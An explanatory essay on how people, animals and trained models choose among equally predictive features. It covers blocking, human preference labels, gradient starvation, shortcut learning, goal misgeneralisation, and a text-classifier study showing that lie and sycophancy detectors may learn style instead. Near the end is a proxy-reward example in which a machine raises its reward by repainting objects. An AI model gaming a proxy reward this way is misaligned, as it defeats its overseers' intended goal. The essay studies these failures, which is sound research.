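In "The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning" (1988), Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children and adults a small new object, gave it a made-up name such as "dax", and asked which other objects were also a dax. Both children and adults tended to extend the name to objects of the same shape, even when the size or texture was very different. This tendency, now called the shape bias, was stronger when they were asked about a name than when they were asked only which objects were alike. So the features people notice depend partly on the task they think they are doing.

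The shape bias is a tendency to choose shape over other features that predict the label equally well. Malhotra and colleagues found a stronger bias, with participants relying on shape even when another feature predicted the label better. A preference for shape cannot explain the failures that occurred when no shape was present.

Blocking is a more general mechanism. If a person or animal has already learned that one signal predicts an outcome, it learns little about a second signal that later appears with the first. Kamin demonstrated this in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (symposium paper 1967, book chapter 1969) with rats that pressed a bar for food. A noise, a light or both came on for three minutes before an electric shock. Rats that expect a shock stop pressing, so Kamin divided the presses during the signal by the total presses during the signal and the three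 minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped completely.

| Training before the test | Median ratio when the light came on alone |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise alone 16 times, then both together 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise alone, 24 times | 0.44 |

Eight pairings of a light with a shock made naive rats fear the light, but produced no measurable fear of it in rats that had already learned that a noise predicted the shock. These rats still noticed the light, since 106 of 153 animals were less suppressed when it was first added to the noise, and only 17 were more suppressed. When the noise and light together meant that no shock was coming, rats learned this after a single trial. Kamin concluded that animals can perceive a new signal without learning from it if it adds no new information.

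Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a formula in 1972. After each trial, every signal that was present changes in strength by

rate × (outcome − total strength of all the signals present).

Suppose the outcome is 1. If the noise comes first, its strength climbs to 1. When the light is added, the difference in the brackets is 0, so the light's strength stays at 0. If the two signals come together from the start and have equal rates, their strengths rise together until they add up to 1, at 0.5 each. Both rats fully expect the shock when noise and light come together, so only a test with one signal can distinguish them.

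A weak cue that is learned first can block a stronger one. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that learns to find fruit by a tree's shape in a season when the tree has no smell, and later ignores the smell even though it is the stronger cue. A supervisor who learned to label by the colour red on her first day might ignore texture for the same reason.

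Blocking also occurs in people, but less reliably. Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023), in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, asked participants to predict allergic reactions to foods. They paired one new food with a food already known to cause the allergy, and another with a food known to be harmless. In two experiments with 400 people in all, the average allergy prediction was 0.47 for the blocked food and 0.85 for the comparison food. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because when the partner is harmless, only the new food can explain the allergy. In their first experiment, with 200 people, the averages were 0.55 and 0.61, and in the version closest to Kamin's the difference was not reliable.

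Other researchers doubt that blocking is robust even in animals. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replied that their experiments differed from Kamin's in ways that matter, including how vivid and how independent the signals were. Soto made the related point that several theories predict weak blocking or none when both signals reach the same sense. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* discusses this point after finding no blocking in adults who learned their way around a virtual maze. The supervisor sees colour, shape and texture with the same sense, so blocking may explain less about her than about a rat that learns from a noise and a light.

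Blocking might explain why people don't learn what lift sounds mean. American lifts must sound once when going up and twice when going down. In *Ears Wide Shut*, Stickgold, Okamoto and colleagues (2023) found that none of 1,173 participants knew this. Yet when they blindfolded 20 people beside a bank of lifts and told them after each guess whether they were right, the median participant worked out the rule in four trials. People could therefore hear the sounds and easily use them when they couldn't see. The researchers offer blocking as one explanation. The other is that the brain responds much less to the second of two identical sounds.

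### Asking people what they went by

The easiest way to find out which features people use is to ask them. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, gives reasons to distrust their answers. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they suggested that position had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

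Moving the stockings would have changed a shopper's choice, so position was a feature she used, whether or not she would call it a reason. She could still honestly say that she chose the pair that felt softest, even if its place in the row made it feel softer.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their choices, they often give a plausible theory of why anyone would choose that way, instead of observing their own thinking. If so, their explanations will be right whenever the plausible cause is the real one. A supervisor who says she sorts rubes by colour is probably right, because colour is an obvious thing to sort by and she can check each label against it as she goes. Someone who compares two essays and says length made no difference is less likely to be right.

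People can also report a rule when they have none. In the lift study by Stickgold and colleagues, 370 of 1,039 people said they could tell a lift's direction blindfolded, but none gave convincing evidence of knowing how. In another part of the study, 85% of participants mostly took a high-pitched tone to mean "up", though American lifts do not signal direction by pitch.

Asking the supervisor can also reveal the purpose of the sorting, which a test of labels cannot. She may say that she uses colour only because it is quick, and that she cares about the metal.

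### Fitting a model to their choices

Psychologists who study expert judgement have often preferred to infer which features experts use from their decisions. They describe each case with one number per feature and look for the weights that best predict the expert's decisions. Paul Hoffman examined this practice in "The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment" (1960). He borrowed "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, an equation can reproduce a clinician's judgements without matching how the clinician makes them.

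Suppose a supervisor looks at colour first and considers shape only if the object is purple. Score colour as +1 for red, 0 for purple and −1 for blue, and shape as +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. The sum

2 × colour + 1 × shape

is positive for everything she calls a rube and negative for everything she calls a blegg. The equation is right about every object, and it correctly implies that changing the shape can sometimes change her label. But it suggests that she weighs colour against shape each time, when in fact she ignores the shape of most objects.

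That is a mild problem compared with what happens when features go together. In the strict factory there are no purple objects, and colour and shape always have the same value, *x*. With weights *a* and *b*, the score is

*a* × colour + *b* × shape = (*a* + *b*) × *x*.

Weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2 all give every object a score of *x*. The data determine only the sum of the weights, however many objects the supervisor has labelled. The first two pairs are also the weights of the two rats from the blocking formula. The rat that learned the noise first has weights of 1 and 0, and the rat that was trained on both signals together has 0.5 and 0.5.

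Statistical software may still print a single answer, because it has a rule for breaking ties. A common one is ridge regression, which selects for a smaller sum of squared weights. That sum is 0.5 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1 for weights of 1 and 0, so the software reports equal weights. A reader could conclude that the supervisor cares equally about colour and shape when she has never considered shape. One red egg would expose the error, because it is classified as a rube with weights of 1 and 0 but scores zero with weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

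Real features rarely match perfectly, but even an imperfect correlation makes it harder to estimate how much weight people give each one. In a linear regression with two features, a correlation of *r* between them multiplies the uncertainty about each weight by 1/√(1 − *r*²). This factor is about 2.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 7 at 0.99, where the researcher needs roughly 50 times as much data to get the same precision as with uncorrelated features.

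### What people go by when they rate AI answers

To find out which features people use when they label answers for training chat assistants, researchers usually fit a statistical model to the labels. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Nobody tells the raters which features to use, and there is no full list of the features on which two answers can differ.

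In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a way to find features without listing them beforehand. For each pair of answers, they turn both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtract one list from the other. They train a small network to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, and the researchers check the description on 300 further pairs. They then measure how each feature relates to which answer people chose, holding the difference in length constant. They applied this method to seven data sets.

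| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in how often people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

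An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain people's choices. Movva and colleagues report that their own method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including some preferences for unsafe answers on LMArena that the earlier method missed.

The method can detect only features that vary between the two answers in a pair. If both answers in every pair were polite, no analysis of the choices could show whether people wanted politeness. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asks one model for four answers that reflect diverse values, so its answers differ more in content.

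Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure the features cause the choices, because their method finds informative features and raters may not use some of them. For example, raters in Community Alignment strongly avoided answers that stressed sustainability, though 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Reading the examples suggested that sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked. The raters were probably judging relevance, but a reward model could learn from the same labels to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant. To tell whether raters dislike sustainability or irrelevance, a researcher would have to do what Malhotra and colleagues did, and show raters answers in which sustainability is relevant.

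Some raters had written down why they chose an answer, so their self-reports can be compared with the features. A language model classified 60.4% of 5,000 explanations as matching at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The explanations therefore carry information about the choices. But a loose explanation can easily match something, as the 33.3% shows, and the two methods could also agree because both picked up the same plausible correlate. *From Weights to Words* (2026) proposes combining the methods by describing in plain language what a preference model has inferred, so that people can edit it. They could then correct a wrong weight, if they know their own reasons well enough to recognise it.

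Pooling raters also hides differences. On Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs did much worse than answers in bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. The readable features don't fully explain raters' choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, predictions from these features scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model not limited to them scored 0.766. Combinations of features may explain some of the gap. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that single features such as length or refusal had weak effects on the HH-RLHF labels, but interactions between them influenced what models learned.

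Labels can carry information about things that no rater was judging. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM and Community Alignment and examined which properties of a pair predicted the reward models' success. On PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of the 21 language models had written each answer, which the reward model could infer only from the text. Raters may have liked the style of some models, so the model's identity could stand in for features they did use. That explanation is harder to apply to Community Alignment, where the reward models did markedly worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These raters did not differ from the others in their English or their topics, but nearly all came from a second round of recruitment.

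Developers also use language models as raters, which changes the features the labels depend on. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to 27,734 pairs of answers, with choices from people and three language models. People and models agreed about 70% of the time. The models favoured answers that stressed concrete, measurable steps, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. On academic and legal questions from Reddit, one of the models, GPT-5.1, agreed with the human votes about 30% of the time, which is below chance. On the academic questions, it preferred longer, more formal answers than people did.

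## Which of several equally predictive features a trained model uses

When colour and shape match the labels equally well, the reason a trained model uses one rather than the other must lie in how training changes the model. For the simplest kind of classifier, we can work out that reason in a few lines of algebra.

### Two features in a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it answers "rube" if the sum is positive and "blegg" if it is negative. It records colour as +*a*₁ for red and −*a*₁ for blue, and shape as +*a*₂ for a cube and −*a*₂ for an egg. Call *a*₁ and *a*₂ the sizes of the two features. In the strict factory, colour and shape always have the same sign, so the sum lies on the correct side of zero by the same distance for every object. This distance is the margin:

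margin = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight a little at a time, in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the error. A small increase in *w*₁ raises the margin by *a*₁ times as much, and a small increase in *w*₂ raises it by *a*₂ times as much. So each step adds *k* × *a*₁ to the first weight and *k* × *a*₂ to the second, where *k* varies from step to step but is the same for both weights. If the weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio *a*₁ to *a*₂. Each feature contributes its weight times its size to the sum, so the contributions have the ratio

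*a*₁² : *a*₂².

If colour has size 2 and shape has size 1, their contributions are in the ratio 4 to 1. If training stops when the margin reaches 1, the weights are 0.4 and 0.2, so colour contributes 0.8 and shape 0.2. A red egg then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a blue cube scores −0.6. Both features affect the score, but the classifier follows colour whenever the two conflict, so someone who looked only at its answers would conclude that it ignores shape.

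This result holds for any measure of error that depends only on the margin, but it depends on the starting weights. If the classifier has already learned to sort by shape, colour gains no weight when it is introduced, as in blocking. With squared error, the training rule is the Rescorla–Wagner formula, with each signal's learning rate proportional to the square of its size.

With more features, the classifier picks the label whose supporting features have the larger total squared size. If colour has size 2, and shape, texture and glow have size 1 each, colour's squared size is 4 and the others add up to 3, so the classifier follows colour in all 14 conflict cases. Training has picked this classifier from the 16,384 that fit the labels. If colour has size 1.5, its squared size is 2.25, and the classifier goes against colour only when all three other features oppose it, which happens in two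 of the 14 cases.

This calculation doesn't include the supervisor or the purpose of the sorting. The size of a feature depends on how someone chose to record it. A width is ten times as large a number in millimetres as in centimetres, and has a hundred times the influence, because influence grows with the square of size. Engineers often rescale inputs to avoid this, but a feature like "red" in an image has no obvious scale. A colour that covers 400 pixels acts like 400 copies of a small feature, which together have the same influence as one pixel-sized feature 20 times as large.

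The training method also affects which features a model uses. At the start of training, the popular Adam method changes every weight in steps of roughly the same length. This makes each feature's contribution proportional to its size rather than to the square of its size. Colour would still contribute twice as much as shape, but less than shape, texture and glow combined.

### What deep networks add

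In a deep network, a feature passes through several layers of weights, so its effect depends on a product of weights. Gradient descent changes each weight in a product in proportion to the others, and a path that is already strong therefore grows faster. Suppose each feature has its own path with two weights in a row, all starting at 0.01. The combined weight of a path starts at 0.0001 and grows like compound interest:

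combined weight = 0.0001 × e^(2 × size × *t*),

where *t* is the amount of training so far. With sizes of 2 and 1, the margin reaches 1 when *t* is about 2.13. Colour then contributes 0.993 and shape contributes 0.007, a ratio of about 140 to 1. The separate paths are essential here. If both features feed into one shared layer of purely linear units, a small start leads back to 4 to 1.

Real classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, an error measure that also works against features learned late. The update from an example is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label, which is 0.5 when the margin is 0, 0.12 when it is 2 and 0.007 when it is 5. Once a network can classify an example confidently by one feature, that example hardly changes any weights, including those that would pick up a second feature.

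*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a setting where common features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and the standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

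They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and learning one affects how the network learns the other. The proof assumes that the network is very wide, which makes it behave almost like a linear function of its weights, and that the features overlap only slightly.

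As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues proposed penalising large outputs during training, so that the network can't keep lowering its error by becoming more confident about the first feature. With this penalty, the network in the crescent example learned the curved boundary again. They also point out that starvation can be useful if the dominant feature stays reliable after training, because a network that ignores the weaker features has less opportunity to overfit. For example, if red always means palladium in a factory, the classifier can ignore texture without making more errors.

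Starvation explains why the first feature to be learned keeps its lead, but not which feature comes first. Several studies of image networks around 2020 suggested that simpler features tend to come first. Harshay Shah and colleagues, in "The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" (2020), joined a handwritten 0 to each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 to each photograph of a truck. Networks trained on these images classified them by the digit alone. Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen (2020) trained networks on pairs of equally predictive features and found that the networks usually relied on the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. Some networks even relied on a simple feature when a complicated one predicted the label better. Luca Scimeca and colleagues (2021) compared several equally predictive visual cues and found that networks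 tended to rely on colour over shape, whereas people usually rely on shape.

### Easy features that predict less well

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Earlier work had often mixed the two together. A feature's size, as in the linear example, affects its availability, and so does the number of layers of processing the model must undo to recover it.

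They generated artificial data with two hidden features, a "core" feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" that was no more reliable. They embedded both in a list of 100 numbers, multiplied the shortcut by a chosen factor to make it more available, and trained networks on 3,200 examples. They then tested each network on 900 combinations of the two features, spaced evenly over their range, and compared its answers with those of the statistically best classifier. The comparison matters because the best classifier also makes some use of the shortcut.

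When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured this feature, the shortcut, even when it was the worse predictor. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but amplified 64-fold relative to the core feature, deeper networks were more biased towards it.

Hermann and colleagues also report that linear models were relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict the 4-to-1 result. Most of the difference comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features, so some weightings were better than others, and a linear classifier can reach the best one by giving a larger feature a smaller weight. In the strict factory, every weighting with the right margin is equally good, so nothing corrects the effect of size.

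They also prove that linear networks have no availability bias, but they measure this bias by whether slightly rescaling one feature changes the learned function differently from rescaling the other. In their analysis, a linear network has only one function to learn, and rescaling a feature can only make that function larger or smaller, so the measure is zero whatever the features' sizes. The function still gives more weight to a larger feature, as derived above.

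For networks with ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit, the same measure is not zero, and if two features are equally predictive, the bias always favours the more available one. But the difference shows up only in the ninth derivative, and the proof relies on an approximation of the network, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

Hermann and colleagues made images of a circle and a square, one larger than the other, in which each shape's colour indicated the label. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown against a mismatched background, such as a water bird on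 land.

Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in a trained model than in this artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut directly and found that availability rose as the shortcut became better correlated with the true label. When a data set contains several shortcuts, the measure can't detect one that the network learns later than the others.

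### Contests between 37 features of text

Most of this evidence comes from small image networks. In 2026 an AI safety researcher ran a similar test on language models, using features that matter more for monitoring AI systems. In one case, a classifier trained to separate computer code with Spanish text from English prose sorted Spanish prose by language rather than by whether it contained code.

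The researcher listed 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, confident or hedged, and accurate or false. Some were mechanical, such as whether a passage was written entirely in capitals. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 could be combined in all four ways. Each of these 663 pairs gave two contests, because the features can go together in two ways (confident with happy and hedged with sad, or confident with sad and hedged with happy), for a total of 1,326. One language model wrote the passages and another checked them. Both classes in a contest drew on the same topics, so topic did not predict the class.

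The main experiments built two kinds of classifier from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The first was the model itself after fine-tuning, which continues its training on the labelled passages and can change all its weights. The second was a probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a passage), with the model's weights left unchanged. Both kinds of classifier then labelled the conflict cases.

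The researcher measured each result in nats, the natural logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives to one label over the other. A result of 5 nats means odds of about 150 to 1. The researcher then looked for a single strength score for each feature, so that the difference between two scores would predict the result of their contest:

result of A against B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

The scores work like chess ratings. To test them, the researcher left out one pair at a time, fitted the scores to the remaining pairs and predicted the result for the pair left out.

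| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct winner for the pair left out | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Average shift when the losing feature is more extreme | 3.7 nats | 0.22 nats |
| Effect of naming the intended feature | usually moves towards it | almost none |

The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. If a developer trains a lie detector on passages in which the lies also share a style, it may well detect the style instead.

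Making the falsehoods more blatant did little to make the classifier use truth instead of tone. In one contest, the training passages were either emotional and false or flat and accurate. The test passage was flat and entirely false, claiming, for example, that clockwork engines under the Atlantic drive the tides. The classifier sorted it by tone, grouping it with the flat, accurate passages at odds of about 270 to 1. Across contests, more extreme versions of the losing feature reversed 58% of the near ties under fine-tuning, but only one of the 663 contests with a probe.

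For probes, the strength scores have a simple explanation, and it is the two-feature derivation again. Changing one feature of a passage moves the model's average activations in some direction by some distance. Call the two movements *d*₁ and *d*₂. In training the features change together, so a simple probe points along *d*₁ + *d*₂. In a conflict case they change in opposite directions, and the probe's score is proportional to

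(*d*₁ − *d*₂) · (*d*₁ + *d*₂) = |*d*₁|² − |*d*₂|².

When two features predict the label equally well, the model relies more on the one that moves its activations further, by a margin equal to the difference between the squares of the two distances. The measured distances predicted how strongly the model relied on each feature well for probes but less well for fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuned models often relied more on a single planted word than on features that moved the average activations further. Nobody has worked out exactly why, though fine-tuning may teach the model to attend to a cue that appears only once.

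Naming the intended feature also affects fine-tuning and probing differently. The researcher added instructions to each passage, for example to classify it by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else. In most conditions, the fine-tuned model then relied more on the named feature, including where it had previously favoured a competing one. With a 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even for lying. The model relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because there was little room for improvement. The instructions came before the passage, so they could have affected the probe too, but its results hardly changed. Naming a feature changed the fine-tuned model's answers but left its internal representation of the passage almost the same. Adding instructions is therefore a simple way to improve a fine-tuned classifier when the trainer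 can describe the intended feature, but it may not help a probe.

A strength score can't always explain which feature a classifier uses. Fine-tuned classifiers used mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but used confidence when the correlation was reversed. Reversing the correlation also changed which feature they used when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with remarks in brackets. This happened almost only with fine-tuning, and usually when the two features had related effects on the activations, but the researcher found no rule that predicted it. So a trainer who finds that a classifier ignores mood in one data set can't assume it will in another where mood goes with the opposite label.

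When two features were nearly tied, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label and so used neither feature. Retraining on the same data in these cases sometimes changed which feature the classifier used.

Ordinary training covers two of the four kinds of passage. The researcher also tried adding a third kind, conflict cases labelled by the intended feature, which moved nearly every pair of features 10 to 20 nats towards the intended one. The classifier then answered correctly on the fourth kind for 69% of pairs, but it usually failed when the other feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats. In the factory, suppose the supervisor intends shape and labels a red egg as a blegg. Two rules still fit the data: a rube is any cube, or a rube must be both red and a cube. They disagree about the blue cube, so a strong preference for colour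 can still affect the answer. When the researcher added single counterexamples, the effect depended on their number, not their share of the data.

The ranking carried over quite well to other models. Probes on four other language models gave almost the same order, and fine-tuned models gave a similar one. Reward models also followed the ranking in a smaller test with 21 features, so a reward model may learn a strong style feature when raters meant a weaker quality feature. But the ranking was less predictive when six features competed at once.

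These numbers warrant caution. The researcher designed the experiments and wrote the report, but left much of the coding to AI tools, which often misread the instructions, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The main worry is the generated passages, which were only spot-checked. The researcher considers the project slightly less rigorous than an interim update from a research training programme and thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but is about 80% confident in the overall picture.

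### Colour against shape in a maze

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards for its actions instead of labels, but several features can match the rewards equally well, as they can with labels. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object in a maze seen from above. Each object had one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring) and one of three colours (red, blue or black). An agent that trains only on red crosses gets the same rewards whether it heads for red things or for crosses.

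Of the 298 agents, some trained on one goal and others on two goals in succession. Some mazes also contained a second object, which carried no reward. Brown and Young tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, including objects with a new colour and two new shapes. They ran 100 mazes for each pair and counted how often the agent reached each object first.

The agents chose between unfamiliar objects in an orderly way, even though training had not taught them how. Chess-style ratings like those for the text features, fitted on three quarters of the object pairs, predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90% of the rest.

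Shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young fitted a model with one strength for each feature, plus terms for how training on one feature affects the others.

| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

These strengths play the same role as the squared sizes in the linear classifier. Under the model, an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on red crosses will value crosses about twice as much as red things. Red is stronger than the diamond, so shape doesn't always come before colour. Agents' behaviour matched this order, and one trained on red diamonds mostly went for red objects. Black was weak, probably because the walls were also black, so a black object stood out only by its shape.

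Agents kept the goals they learned early. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds, although the second stage gave no reward for them. Another agent, trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, came to value red more and learned much less about crosses than an agent trained on red crosses alone. Although the cross is the strongest feature in the table, the colour learned earlier had blocked it, much as the noise blocked the light for Kamin's rats.

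Brown and Young compared versions of their model to measure how much an agent's training history matters. The full version picked the favoured object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 77.3% for a version given only the last stage of training and 87.1% for one given all the stages but not their order. Including the earlier stages therefore improved accuracy, but including their order made little difference on average. The order mattered most when the two goals shared a feature.

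Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. The agents usually went for the gem, which matched the line's original colour but not its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the comparison was unfair, because the reduced image that the agents received left out the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents there.

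The researchers first trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Most still went for the yellow gem over a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, as if they now preferred shape.

The explanation is that an image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. To an agent that uses the green channel, a green line looks just like the goal and a red line doesn't. Both channels give the same rewards, so the choice between them is arbitrary. In mazes with a plain black background, agents that favoured a green line over a red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounted for about 56% of the variation between agents in the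 second. Some of what looked like a preference for shape was therefore a preference for a colour channel, which no person would think of as a separate feature.

The colour channel doesn't fully explain which feature an agent uses. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on a red line to prefer red, because red is visible in only one channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers had no explanation. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line and still navigated well. Someone who trained just one agent would very probably have missed that outcome.

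The colours explain part of the disagreement between the two maze studies. In Brown and Young's mazes, red and blue each used one channel. If an agent trained on red crosses chooses a blue cross, it can't be matching the red channel, so this is better evidence for a preference for shape than the green line was. The shapes may matter too. A cross was much stronger than a diamond, and a plain line could be a weak shape, but neither pair of researchers tested the other's objects.

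Brown and Young attribute their result to a tendency of convolutional networks to favour shape over colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used convolutional networks, so this tendency can't be the whole explanation. The two studies used different network designs, mazes and amounts of training. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, though their averages cover many related sequences. Whether an agent prefers colour or shape may be too coarse a question for a trainer, since the answer varied with the particular colour, the particular shape and sometimes the random seed.

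### Attribution maps

All these studies identify the feature by testing a model on conflict cases. An attribution map, which is meant to show the parts of an image that mattered most to the model's decision, may be a quicker way to identify it. In 2019, such a map highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the classifier was relying on the watermark.

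Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, checked whether a map would look different if the watermark carried no information. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with the watermark on half of each, and one with no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The scores below run from 50 for guessing to 100 for perfect separation of cats and dogs.

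| Training images | Test: watermark mostly on dogs | Test: watermark on half of each | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark on half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row scored 13 points lower once the watermark no longer indicated the animal, which shows that they had used it when it helped. The networks in the middle row had no similar drop.

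The maps did not reflect this difference. Clark and colleagues applied five common attribution methods and measured how much importance each gave to the area of the watermark, relative to the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Even networks trained without any watermarks produced maps that highlighted it. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge filter, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

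An explanation method can be right to give an uninformative watermark some importance, because a network trained on the balanced images may need to detect the watermark to subtract it from the animal behind it. That can't explain the importance given to watermarks in networks trained without them. The experiment covers one kind of network and five explanation methods at their default settings, so other methods might do better. But with these methods, a trainer who saw a bright watermark on the map would have drawn the same conclusion about all three classifiers and been right about only one. Testing the classifiers on images where the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs was enough to distinguish them.

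## Proxies that reproduce the supervisor's labels

The watermark that appeared mostly on dogs was a proxy, which is a feature or combination of features that reproduces the training labels without being the intended feature. Clark and colleagues added the watermark themselves, so they knew which correlation to break. A trainer usually doesn't know this, and the proxy may be something nobody would think to test. It may even be a combination in which having the intended feature makes an object less likely to receive the label.

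### A reward with the wrong sign on red

Armstrong gives an example. Let each feature be 1 if an object has it and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that a machine earns the following reward for each object it calls a rube:

cube + 0.5 × smooth + 0.5 × dark − red.

A rube scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 and a blegg scores 0. Counting red objects gives the same results, so the two rules agree on every batch in training.

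| Object | Counting red objects | Armstrong's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, glowing cube | 1 | 0 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | −1 |
| Blue, smooth, glowing egg | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 2 |

Training determines only the sum of the weights, as in the models fitted to a supervisor's choices, so weights of 10 for cube and −3 for each of the others would fit equally well.

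A machine that can only sort will put some unusual objects in the wrong bin, but one with a paint sprayer can do more damage by painting a rube blue. This doubles the machine's reward for that rube from 1 to 2, while the supervisor counts one fewer rube.

Training from zero weights would not produce this reward, because gradient descent would give all four features the same positive weight. But training often starts from nonzero weights. Suppose the machine learned in an earlier job to reject red objects as damaged, so red starts at −2 and the other features at 0. Each rube raises all four weights by the same amount, and training stops when they add up to 1. That leaves 0.75 on each of the other features and −1.25 on red. The machine now sorts every training object correctly despite its negative weight on red.

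### Evidence and target

Suppose the machine later has to sort some objects when it can see only their colour. It accepts the red ones, even though red itself takes 1 away from the score. The machine has also learned how the features go together, and every red object in training was a smooth, dark cube, so it fills in those missing features. They add 2, which makes the total 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.

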